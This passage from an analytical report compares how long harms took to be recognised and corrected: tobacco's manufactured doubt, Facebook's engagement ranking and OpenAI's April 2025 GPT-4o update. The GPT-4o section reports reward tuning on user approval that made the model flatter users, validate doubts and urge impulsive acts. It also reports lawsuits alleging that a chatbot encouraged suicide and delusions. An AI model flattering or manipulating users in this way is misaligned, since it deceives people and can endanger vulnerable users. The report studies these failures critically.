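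In 1954 tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR), with a prominent geneticist as its scientific director. They said it would fund independent research into whether smoking caused lung cancer. That year the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized favorable studies and questioned the rest. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* quotes a 1978 memo by a tobacco company's general counsel: "Originally, CTR was organized as a public relations effort."

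Whistleblowers leaked the first of these internal papers in the mid-1990s, and legal settlements in 1998 released millions more. The settlement with 46 states also dissolved the Council and two other industry bodies. Two years later Philip Morris started a new research program structured like one of them, and three of its six scientific advisers had worked with that body.

The US government sued the major cigarette makers under a racketeering law in 1999. After a nine-month trial without a jury, the federal judge ruled that they had defrauded consumers in most of the ways the government alleged (Kessler, 2006, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*). She found that scientists did not reach a consensus on smoking and disease until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. A company could therefore have said honestly in 1955 that the question was still open. The companies committed fraud by denying any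 link while acknowledging one in their own documents.

An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009, but the penalties were light. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Kessler said an earlier appeals decision had limited what she could impose. She ordered the companies to publish corrective statements about smoking, and they contested the wording for years. They tried to rewrite text that the appeals court had already approved, which she called "ridiculous" in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016). The statements finally ran in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

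### The techniques

The industry's demand for certainty became most explicit in the dispute over passive smoking. A large European study published in 1998 found 16 percent more lung cancer among non-smokers married to smokers, a relative risk of 1.16. Philip Morris was lobbying for standards of "good epidemiological practice" under which officials would disregard any relative risk below 2. A trade association of chemical manufacturers wrote the first draft of these standards. The rule would have excluded the European result however large and careful the study. Small relative risks deserve extra care because a modest bias can produce them, but they can still mean many cases of cancer when as many people are exposed as they are to other people's smoke.

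Tobacco companies also paid for research that drew attention away from smoking. Their law firms funded studies of genes, stress and low-protein diets as possible explanations for smokers' diseases. At the industry's Center for Indoor Air Research, 70 percent of the projects that passed scientific review concerned pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Some of this research was sound. The industry's committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, because another cause of the disease made it easier to question the role of cigarettes.

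Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany in 1970, and company executives decided which of its findings to release. They did not publish evidence that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales.

In another case, tobacco companies wanted to rebut Takeshi Hirayama, who had linked lung cancer in Japanese women to their husbands' smoking. The companies argued that some of the women counted as non-smokers actually smoked, and paid for a Japanese study to support the claim. A tobacco law firm managed the project, and an industry consultant published it in 1995 as sole author. Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, learned of the publication only years later. He still had the data, and reported that the article had left out results that did not support the companies' argument and that its conclusion changed when the full data were used.

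Scientists who found harm could expect personal attacks like those Needleman faced over lead. Bero reports that tobacco companies questioned researchers' integrity, sued for their data and reanalyzed it with unsuitable methods. They also paid consultants around the world to criticize unwelcome studies. The purpose, according to notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London, was to "keep the controversy alive". The industry supported a 1998 US law that let anyone request the data behind federally funded research. Such openness can improve science, but the law did not apply to company-funded research.

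The companies used lawyers to keep their own data private. Lawyers at Brown & Williamson screened scientific reports so that the company could claim attorney-client privilege over them. In 1986 its counsel advised that the parent company should "cease producing information in Canada, Germany, Brazil and other places" where the results might help people suing it.

Other industries used some of these methods before tobacco companies did. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that sugar producers set up a research foundation in 1943, and that the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director. Ethyl began funding Kehoe's work on lead even earlier.

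### Does funding change the conclusions?

In 1998, Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75. After adjusting for each review's quality, topic, date and peer-review status, they found that the odds of reaching that conclusion were 88.4 times as high for reviews whose authors had industry ties.

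That figure is a ratio of odds, though people often read it as "about 90 times more likely". Industry-linked reviews were about seven times as likely as other reviews to reach a "harmless" verdict (94 percent compared with 13 percent). The odds of that verdict were 29 to 2 for industry-linked reviews and 10 to 65 for the others, which gives a ratio of about 94 before adjustment. The adjusted estimate is imprecise, with a range of 16 to 477, because so few industry-linked reviews found any harm.

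An earlier study compared 297 articles from symposia on passive smoking with 100 articles from scientific journals. It found that 46 percent of the symposium articles agreed with the tobacco industry's position, versus 20 percent of the journal articles. Tobacco interests had sponsored only six of the eleven symposia, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of funding. The effect in medicine is smaller but consistent. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than other studies.

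None of this proves that money changed a particular scientist's mind, because companies can choose people who already agree with them. To explain the difference, Bero points to which questions the sponsor asks, how the researchers run the study and whether the results are published. The quality of the methods doesn't explain it. The effect on an official reading the literature is much the same whether a company persuaded a skeptic or found one.

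### How true results can mislead

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test whether a propagandist could mislead policymakers without falsifying anything. Scientists in the model compare two treatments. The old one works half the time and the new one works slightly more often, but nobody knows this at the start. Each scientist begins with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment and tests it on a fixed number of patients if that confidence is above 50 percent. The scientists share results with their neighbors in a network and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

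Policymakers do no experiments. They begin skeptical, listen to some of the scientists and update in the same way. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on only those in which the new treatment failed more often than it worked. (In the tobacco case, the true but unwelcome theory would be that smoking causes disease.)

Propagandists get most of their material from small studies. Suppose a new treatment really works 55 percent of the time and scientists have 1,000 patients in total.

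| How scientists divide the patients | Chance that a study points the wrong way | Expected number of such studies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 studies of 10 | 26% | 26 |
| 10 studies of 100 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 1 study of 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.001 |

Suppose a policymaker is 25 percent confident in the new treatment and thinks its true success rate is either 55 or 45 percent. Each success then multiplies the odds in its favor by 55/45, or 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount. If ten scientists with 10 patients each together report 55 successes and 45 failures, the odds are multiplied by 7.4 and the policymaker's confidence rises to 71 percent.

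Suppose the field has 20 such scientists, all running honest studies whose combined results favor the new treatment. By chance, about five of the studies will still make the treatment look worse, with perhaps 17 successes and 33 failures among them. If the propagandist forwards those five, the odds fall by a factor of 25 and the policymaker's confidence drops to 9 percent.

Part of this drop comes from counting some results twice. If two of the five studies, with 7 successes and 13 failures, came from scientists the policymaker had already heard from, counting them once would leave confidence at 25 percent. Weatherall and colleagues found that removing double counting weakened the propagandist's influence, but the general pattern remained.

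In their simulations, policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when studies were larger and when the new treatment was much better than the old one. If more scientists joined the field but policymakers still listened to the same number, policymakers often did worse, because the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. A long scientific debate also helped the propagandist whenever misleading results already outweighed the honest reports.

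A propagandist who funds experiments does best by making them as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, the propagandist could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the failures, about 450, so that the treatment would seem to policymakers never to work. Even a well-meaning journalist can slow the acceptance of a true result. In a model where a journalist reported one study on each side every round, policymakers never learned faster than when they saw randomly chosen results, and often learned much more slowly.

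In the model, policymakers take every result at face value. A real official who knew that a company was forwarding only favorable studies could discount them, although this is harder when the company hides its role. The model also fits the disputes over passive smoking and low-level lead better than the one over smoking and lung cancer, because passive smoking and low-level lead have effects that are small compared with the natural variation among people. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by ten or more, so few reasonably large studies would have missed it by chance, and the industry relied more on alternative explanations for the link.

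### How much of the delay does deceit explain?

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that the tobacco industry's strategy worked, and that a few prestigious scientists helped carry it into later disputes such as the one over climate change. The epidemiologist David Michaels makes a similar case in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), which describes how consulting firms sold these methods to other industries. The internal documents are strong evidence that companies intended to cause delay, but it is harder to prove that they succeeded. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that tobacco regulation might have been slow anyway, because smoking was part of everyday life, even for doctors and legislators, and the industry gave politicians a lot of money.

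The dates for tobacco set some limits on the answer.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First mass use | 1880s, with machine-made cigarettes |
| First credible warning | 1939 |
| Accepted evidence of harm | 1964 |
| First binding rule | United States 1966, for warning labels; ban on broadcast advertising 1971 |
| Near-complete end of use | Not yet; about one American adult in nine still smoked in the early 2020s |
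| Recovery | Former smokers' risk of lung cancer roughly halves in ten years but stays raised |

The industry's joint campaign began in 1954, so it covered only the last ten years of the 25-year recognition delay. Even if scientists would otherwise have agreed at once in 1954, the campaign could account for no more than 40 percent of that delay. The decision delay was two years, but the first rule was weak, and Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration broad power over tobacco until 2009. Doubt about the science cannot fully explain those 45 years, since the government's own experts had settled the main question in 1964. About two-fifths of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, many of them were addicted, and cigarettes brought in taxes and supported jobs.

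Secrecy also cannot explain the whole 42-year delay before European regulators acted on PFOA's immune effects, because the EPA had the full monkey study for the last 20 of those years.

Coria and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve deceit. Many regulators require companies to submit safety studies before selling a product, so producers generate the first evidence. Academics usually study a hazard later, once it is easy to measure and the research is likely to be funded and published. By then, the official assessment may already rest on the producer's studies, which follow standard test methods and are easier for an agency to process. Researchers outside the regulatory system have published environmental measurements for fewer than 20,000 of the roughly 350,000 registered chemicals and mixtures.

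This account describes ordinary incentives well, but companies concealed evidence in its two main examples, asbestos and PFAS, so these cases can't show how long the delay would have been if producers had been honest. The practical point still holds, because an agency that has only a company's studies depends on that company even if nobody lies. AI developers also control much of the early evidence about their systems, as a later section discusses. Since 2021, European rules have required companies to report the studies they commission for food-safety applications when they plan them, to prevent them from leaving out unfavorable ones. Nobody has yet established whether this has made the evidence more complete.

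Scientists' own habits add to the delay. In *Science for precautionary decision-making*, Grandjean counted how often 78 environmental journals covered particular chemicals from 2000 to 2009. Lead had 8,926 article links. Thirteen widely produced chemicals that the EPA considered most in need of data had 352 combined, and five of them had none. Researchers already have the instruments and methods to study lead, and their careers depend on publishing often. Grandjean includes himself in the criticism because he has written many papers on lead and mercury.

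Grandjean also blames the way scientists guard against false alarms. They typically accept a 5 percent chance of reporting an effect that isn't there, but a 20 percent chance of missing a real one. Suppose a small study estimates that a chemical raises the risk of a disease by 20 percent, with a plausible range from a 10 percent decrease to a 60 percent increase. Many scientists would call this "not significant", and an official could easily take that to mean "safe". Grandjean wants the official to also ask how large the effect might be, which here is as much as a 60 percent increase. Wildlife biologists found that, at the usual standard, monitoring would fail to confirm 55 percent of steep declines in polar bear populations. A looser standard would catch more real hazards but also produce more false alarms.

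The latency of the harms and the real benefits of the products explain more of the delay. Lung cancers from smoking and asbestos take decades to develop, so nobody could count them until long after exposure became widespread. DDT stopped typhus and asbestos made brakes safer, so even a fully informed government would have had reasons to hesitate. Cigarettes were much less useful, but smokers enjoyed them and found it hard to stop.

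The cases suggest that deceit was neither necessary nor sufficient for a long delay. British officials left asbestos off their list of industrial diseases in 1906 because nobody had checked the reported deaths. DuPont disputed the CFC theory for years, yet the United States banned most CFC spray cans within four years of the first warning. Deceit probably added the most delay where an industry controlled the research and the harm was hard to see in any one person, as with leaded gasoline. Politicians who are reluctant to act can use scientific doubt as an excuse, so the causes interact and nobody can credibly assign each an exact share of the delay.

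### Honest dissent

Critics of the idea of manufactured doubt say the phrase can be used to dismiss anyone who questions a popular conclusion. When the EPA assessed passive smoking in the early 1990s, the tobacco industry made some valid criticisms, and the agency revised its report in response. Bero says the report improved, although the large number of comments probably delayed it.

Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, is a harder case. In the late 1950s he suggested that some inherited trait might make people both want to smoke and develop lung cancer. He was a smoker and a paid consultant to tobacco manufacturers, but his argument was logically sound, and attacking his funding could not have refuted it. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues took the objection seriously and refuted it in 1959. They showed that if smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers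 and a hidden trait explained all of it, that trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found anything close to that.

A charge of manufactured doubt therefore needs evidence about conduct, such as a company denying in public what its own scientists accept, or hiding results that contradict its argument. Kessler had that kind of evidence, and she still rejected part of the government's case. Without such evidence, an official can reasonably treat a critic's funding as a reason to ask for the full data, and then judge the argument on its merits. Ignoring company research altogether would be a mistake, because when a product is new there may be no other research.

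## Social media feeds and chatbots that left out users' well-being

Social media feeds and chatbots should be the easiest products in which to correct an objective after release, because a company can change them for every user within a day or two. By contrast, a manufacturer that drops a harmful chemical has to redesign its product, and whatever it has already sold stays in pipes, soil and blood. Feeds and chatbots are also the closest precedent for the proposal to revise AI objectives, because engineers write the objective down as numbers.

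### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens Facebook, software predicts how likely they are to like, react to, share or comment on each of the many posts it could show them. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals first. The proxy objective is engagement, which a company can count and which keeps people looking at advertisements. This objective leaves out whether people are better off for using the feed.

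*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to report the weights that Facebook introduced in 2018. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. These points were multiplied according to how well the people knew each other. The table applies three of the weights to two posts, using invented probabilities.

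| Post | Like (1 point) | Reaction (5) | Comment (30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.60 |
| An attack on a political party | 5% | 10% | 4% | 1.75 |

The attack goes to the top of the feed, although it draws fewer responses in total. A comment adds the same amount to the sum whether it thanks somebody or insults them.

### The change of 2018

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the new ranking in January 2018 as a way to encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to friends and family, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. Facebook was revising the feed's objective for the sake of users' well-being, which the earlier objective had left out. The company also had a business reason, since comments, likes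 and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

Facebook drew on user surveys to set the weights. KVIA reports that Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who they were interacting with than about the type of interaction. But the surveys covered people's own exchanges, so they could not show how publishers and politicians would behave once they learned what the new ranking favored.

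Some results were good. Time on the site fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and users found posts from close friends more meaningful. Yet many users said in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had become worse. That autumn, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained that its divisive posts were spreading while its other work was not. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80 percent and blamed the new ranking. Data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares, which contained unusually large amounts of misinformation and violent content.

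Outsiders had noticed too. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) described a tracking company's data, which showed articles on divisive topics rising in the feed.

The internal documents are good evidence of what employees found and when, but weaker evidence of how much damage the ranking did, partly because publishers who had lost traffic had reasons to complain. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes an outside study in which shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of Democratic parties. The researchers said it was difficult to know why. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before the site existed.

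### What Facebook altered

One fix was to stop counting the angry emoji. In 2017, Facebook had given all emoji reactions five times the weight of a like, and The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an employee who warned that this could favor controversial content. By September 2020, Facebook had cut the weight on anger to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and Nieman Lab (2021) notes that they stayed just as active. In the table above, the same fix would cut the political attack's score from 1.75 points to 1.25. The attack would still score about twice as high as the photo, because most of the attack's points come from comments.

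A second fix was to reduce the part of the formula that promoted posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed from user to user. Early tests showed that this slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook did it for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020. The team wanted to go further, but according to a colleague's memo, Zuckerberg would not launch a further change if it meant a "material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, three and a half years after the new ranking began, the company said it was expanding tests that put less weight on likely comments and shares for political posts.

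The revised objective was still a proxy, and it had its own side effects. The company then judged proposed corrections partly by whether they lowered the flawed metric.

### Experiments that changed the ranking

Randomized experiments can show how people would have fared with a different feed, which memos cannot. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment conducted with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. About 23,400 Facebook users and 21,400 Instagram users took part. For three months, some kept the normal ranking while others saw posts in chronological order.

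People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both sites. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language but more material from untrustworthy sources. Their views on issues, feelings about the other party and political knowledge did not change detectably. In a parallel experiment, the team removed all reshares, the feature Facebook's data scientists had blamed. Participants saw less political news and knew less about current events but were no less polarized.

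These null results count against the simplest explanation, that the ranking makes each reader angrier. But Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the usual one. The experiment also could not test the effect that the 2019 memos described, because everyone outside it kept the old ranking, and parties and publishers therefore had no reason to change what they posted.

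Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 users of X, formerly Twitter, to have the feed algorithm on or off for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on moved people toward conservative positions on some issues, but turning it off did not move them back, apparently because they still followed the accounts they had added while it was on. This could help explain why Guess's team found no effect when it turned the ranking off. Neither switch changed how much people disliked the other party.

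Targeted changes to feeds have had more effect on polarization. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to find posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. It is unknown whether such a small shift lasts.

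### How far the evidence on well-being goes

Most of the ranking experiments measured political outcomes. The closest large test of well-being, by Allcott and colleagues (2025), paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Those who left Facebook improved by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression, and those who left Instagram improved by 0.04. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. If removing the whole feed does no more than that for the average adult, reordering it is unlikely to do much more, although the effects on a few people could still be large.

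Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments on social media use and found an average effect on mental health that he could not distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who think social media has seriously harmed teenagers, objected that his average mixed day-long breaks from social media with breaks of several weeks, and that the longer breaks did improve mental health.

Studies of adults in an election season also provide little evidence about 13-year-olds. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. However, Braghieri and colleagues (2022) compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. Most of this happened before Facebook had a news feed, so it is evidence that the product harmed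 students, perhaps by leading them to compare themselves with one another, but not that engagement ranking did.

### Verdicts and a settlement that mostly spare the ranking

Courts acted before scientists agreed. In 2021, press reports said that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenage girls. An investigation followed and led 29 states to sue in 2023, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The first verdicts came in March 2026. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child.

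American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs therefore challenged design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The Los Angeles jury found that negligence was a substantial factor in one person's harm, but it did not decide whether social media explains a national trend. Meta is appealing, and says teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

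In August, New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid likened Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to their pollution, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). He ordered the company to pay another $567 million and to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* explains that he held that other causes of the state's mental health problems did not excuse Meta.

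Biedscheid did not order Meta to change its ranking algorithms. *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026) quotes the order as granting "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". Biedscheid reasoned that restricting Meta alone would harm it, because its competitors also used autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations. This concern is reasonable, and it is also a reason to expect little from lawsuits against one company at a time.

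Later that month Meta settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that $12 billion is guaranteed. Most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms. Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default, limit their use at night and let them switch to a chronological feed, but it can keep infinite scroll. An independent auditor will have access to internal data, but Meta does not have to follow its recommendations, and the states apparently have to keep its reports confidential.

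Thousands of other suits are pending. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, and Snap followed in November, so no jury heard the evidence.

Legislators in some other countries acted earlier. Since 2022, Chinese rules have required platforms to let users switch off personalized recommendations. Since 2023, the European Union has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Australia went further in December 2025 and barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms.

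### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT shows the same problem over a much shorter period. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model first learns from example answers, then goes through reinforcement learning. In this second stage, several reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's final behavior.

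An update to the GPT-4o model added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. People often approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

That can happen without any signal becoming worse. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. At 50 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The order flips when the weight on approval passes about 43 percent, which nobody could predict from either signal alone.

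Sharma and colleagues had already found, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. OpenAI's own published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests that a new version had to pass before release measured it.

The existing tests gave favorable results. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version, but such trials relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new signal also rewarded, so they were unlikely to expose the fault. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable results, launched the update, and later said that was the wrong decision.

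OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April 2025, and it reached everyone the next day. The updated model praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April and that paying users were due to get it that day. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

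OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said that behavior or personality problems could now block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to consider letting volunteers try some updates first. These changes address the fault directly, but they depend on the company acting on a few people's unease even when its metrics are favorable.

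### Lawsuits over chatbots

The rollback restored a model that some families blame for much worse harm. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged it over months of conversation. He died about two weeks before the April update. Seven more suits followed in November, some over delusions that users said the chatbot had reinforced. OpenAI denies responsibility.

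Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued in October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. No court has yet decided whether the claims are true. ChatGPT has so many users that some would have fallen into crisis whatever it wrote, so it is hard to establish cause from individual cases, even when the transcripts are disturbing.

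OpenAI also had difficulty withdrawing the model. When it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored access for paying customers within days. People who had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner were defending the trait that critics wanted removed. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

### Why one correction took days and another took years

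Facebook's engineers could have set the weight on angry reactions to zero about as quickly as OpenAI restored its old model, but three years passed between the first warnings and the change. The flattery from OpenAI's model was visible in single replies, which users copied and mocked in public over a weekend, and OpenAI lost little by restoring the old model. The effects of Facebook's ranking were spread across millions of people and showed up in surveys and in the habits of political parties, and correcting them threatened a metric the company cared about.

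The chatbot's slower harms look more like Facebook's. Two days of monitoring would not reveal a delusion that builds up over months, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not focused on how many people were seeking deeply personal advice. A company can fix software overnight, but only after somebody has noticed the harm and decided to act.

### The dates of the two cases

| Event | Engagement-ranked feeds | GPT-4o update |
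|---|---|---|
| First use | About 2009 | 24 April 2025 |
| First credible warning | 2017, inside Facebook | 2023, about training on approval; testers' doubts shortly before launch |
| Accepted evidence of harm | Open; still disputed | 27 April 2025, by OpenAI |
| First binding rule | China 2022; European Union 2023 | None; OpenAI corrected it voluntarily |
| Near-complete end of use | Open | 29 April 2025 |
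| Recovery | Open | Model: immediate; affected users: unknown |

The recognition delay for feeds has lasted nine years so far. The first binding rules came five or six years after the first warning, before any scientific agreement, and a settlement affecting how feeds rank content took nine years in the United States. OpenAI recognized the fault in the GPT-4o update three days after the update's first use and removed it two days later. That recognition came about a year and a half after the published warning of 2023.

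## How long recognition and correction took

The delays in the separate cases are comparable only if the dates behind them follow the same rules:

- The first credible warning is the earliest year in which someone with relevant expertise recorded, from evidence or a known mechanism, that a product was doing harm or would do so. It counts even if a company kept it secret.
- Acceptance is the year of the study or official review after which most specialists outside the industry stopped disputing the harm.
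- The first binding rule is the first lasting law or regulation that limited the harm, however weak.
- The phase-out ends when the main use has stopped in the places named.

### The cases side by side

All figures are in years unless marked otherwise. A negative decision delay means that a government acted before specialists agreed.

| Case | Recognition | Decision | Phase-out | First warning to first rule |
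|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline, American roads | 57 | −6 | 22 | 51 |
| Asbestosis, Britain | 32 | 1 | 68 | 33 |
| CFCs, richer countries | 14 | −10 | 18 | 4 |
| DDT, American farms | 24 | −2 | 5 | 22 |
| PCBs | 34 | 3 | Over 50 so far | 37 |
| PFOS | 24 | 4 | 20 so far | 28 |
| PFOA | 42 | 5 | 9 so far | 47 |
| Cigarettes, United States | 25 | 2 | 60 so far | 27 |
| PFAS as a class | 11, still disputed | Open | Open | Open |
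| Engagement-ranked feeds | 9 so far | Rule came first | Open | 5 |
| GPT-4o update | About 1.5 | No rule | 2 days | No rule |

For the first eight cases, the median recognition delay was 28.5 years, and the median time from warning to rule was 30.5 years. Recognition was the longest stage for leaded gasoline, DDT, PFOS and PFOA, and the phase-out was the longest for asbestos, CFCs, PCBs and cigarettes. The median decision delay was only 1.5 years.

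Measuring the decision delay only up to the first rule makes governments look quicker than they were when that rule was weak. The delay from the scientific agreement of 1964 on mesothelioma and smoking would be 35 years if it ran until Britain banned asbestos, and 45 years if it ran until Congress gave regulators broad power over tobacco.

The table counts only lasting rules. More than 300 acute factory poisonings, by the Oxford Lead Symposium's count, led to short-lived American bans on leaded gasoline in the mid-1920s. If the table included those bans, leaded gasoline would have the quickest first rule, at about two years, although American drivers used it for another seven decades.

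A single row may not show every delay linked to a hazard. The asbestosis row, for example, leaves out the cancers asbestos causes. The Independent puts the time from first reports to accepted proof at about 20 years for lung cancer and 25 for mesothelioma.

### A stricter test for the first warning

Some warnings look credible only in hindsight, so a stricter rule would accept only a study or experiment that outsiders could read and that tested for the damage itself.

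| Case | Stricter first warning | Recognition | First warning to first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | 1969, clinical studies | 10 | 4 |
| Asbestosis | 1911, experiments on rats | 19 | 20 |
| CFCs | 1985, measured loss of ozone | 3 | −7 |
| DDT | 1947, toxicity paper | 22 | 20 |
| PCBs | 1937, experiments on rats | 33 | 36 |
| PFOS | 2000, monkey studies reach the EPA | 2 | 6 |
| PFOA | 2000, monkey studies reach the EPA | 12 | 17 |
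| Cigarettes | 1950, large patient studies | 14 | 16 |

The date for lead comes from Our World in Data, which says that no clinical study had shown harm to people before then. That can be true only of everyday exposure, since lead had killed factory workers in 1924. The DDT date is that of the earliest toxicity paper listed in Rolf Halden's *Characteristics and Meta Data of Specific Contaminants of Emerging Concern*.

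Under the stricter rule, the median recognition delay falls from 28.5 years to 13, and the median time from warning to regulation falls from 30.5 years to 16.5. Most of the reduction comes from leaving out years in which nobody independent was studying the harm. Lead's recognition delay, for example, drops from 57 years to 10. Because the stricter rule also ignores predictions, it produces an odd result for CFCs, dating the first warning seven years after the American spray-can ban.

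The looser dates are better for measuring how long people stayed exposed after someone could have investigated, while the stricter ones are better for judging how officials responded to the evidence they had. Even then, judging them in hindsight can be fair. According to *Asbestos as an example for the long duration for a fight*, Britain's factory department considered asbestos in 1911 and 1917 and both times found too little evidence to act. In 1934 Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories in Britain, wrote that "opportunities for discovery and prevention of asbestos disease were badly missed", a remark Gee and Greenberg quote at the start of their history.

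### Halden's fourteen years

Counting papers is a way to measure delay without choosing a first warning by hand. In early 2014, Halden's *Epistemology of Contaminants of Emerging Concern and Literature Meta-analysis* counted the papers published each year on 12 contaminants, including DDT, perchlorate, the antibacterial triclosan and microplastics, for a total of more than 143,000. Halden used the number of papers as a stand-in for concern, which nobody can measure directly.

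By his definition, concern about a contaminant began when the number of papers published on it each year rose above a baseline of at least seven years. The number had to rise in at least four years out of five, by an average of at least 17 percent a year, which roughly doubles it over that period. Concern peaked in the year with the most papers. Ten of the contaminants had already peaked, an average of 14.1 years after concern began (standard deviation 3.6). Interest then took an average of another 14.5 years to settle, based on only three contaminants.

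Arizona State University's *Study charts chemicals for potential health concerns* (2023) describes the 14 years as running from initial safety concerns to the height of concern "and appropriate action", but the study measured neither endpoint. Halden dates the onset of concern about DDT to 1961 and its peak to 1972, a span of 11 years. Government biologists had warned about DDT in 1945, 27 years before that peak.

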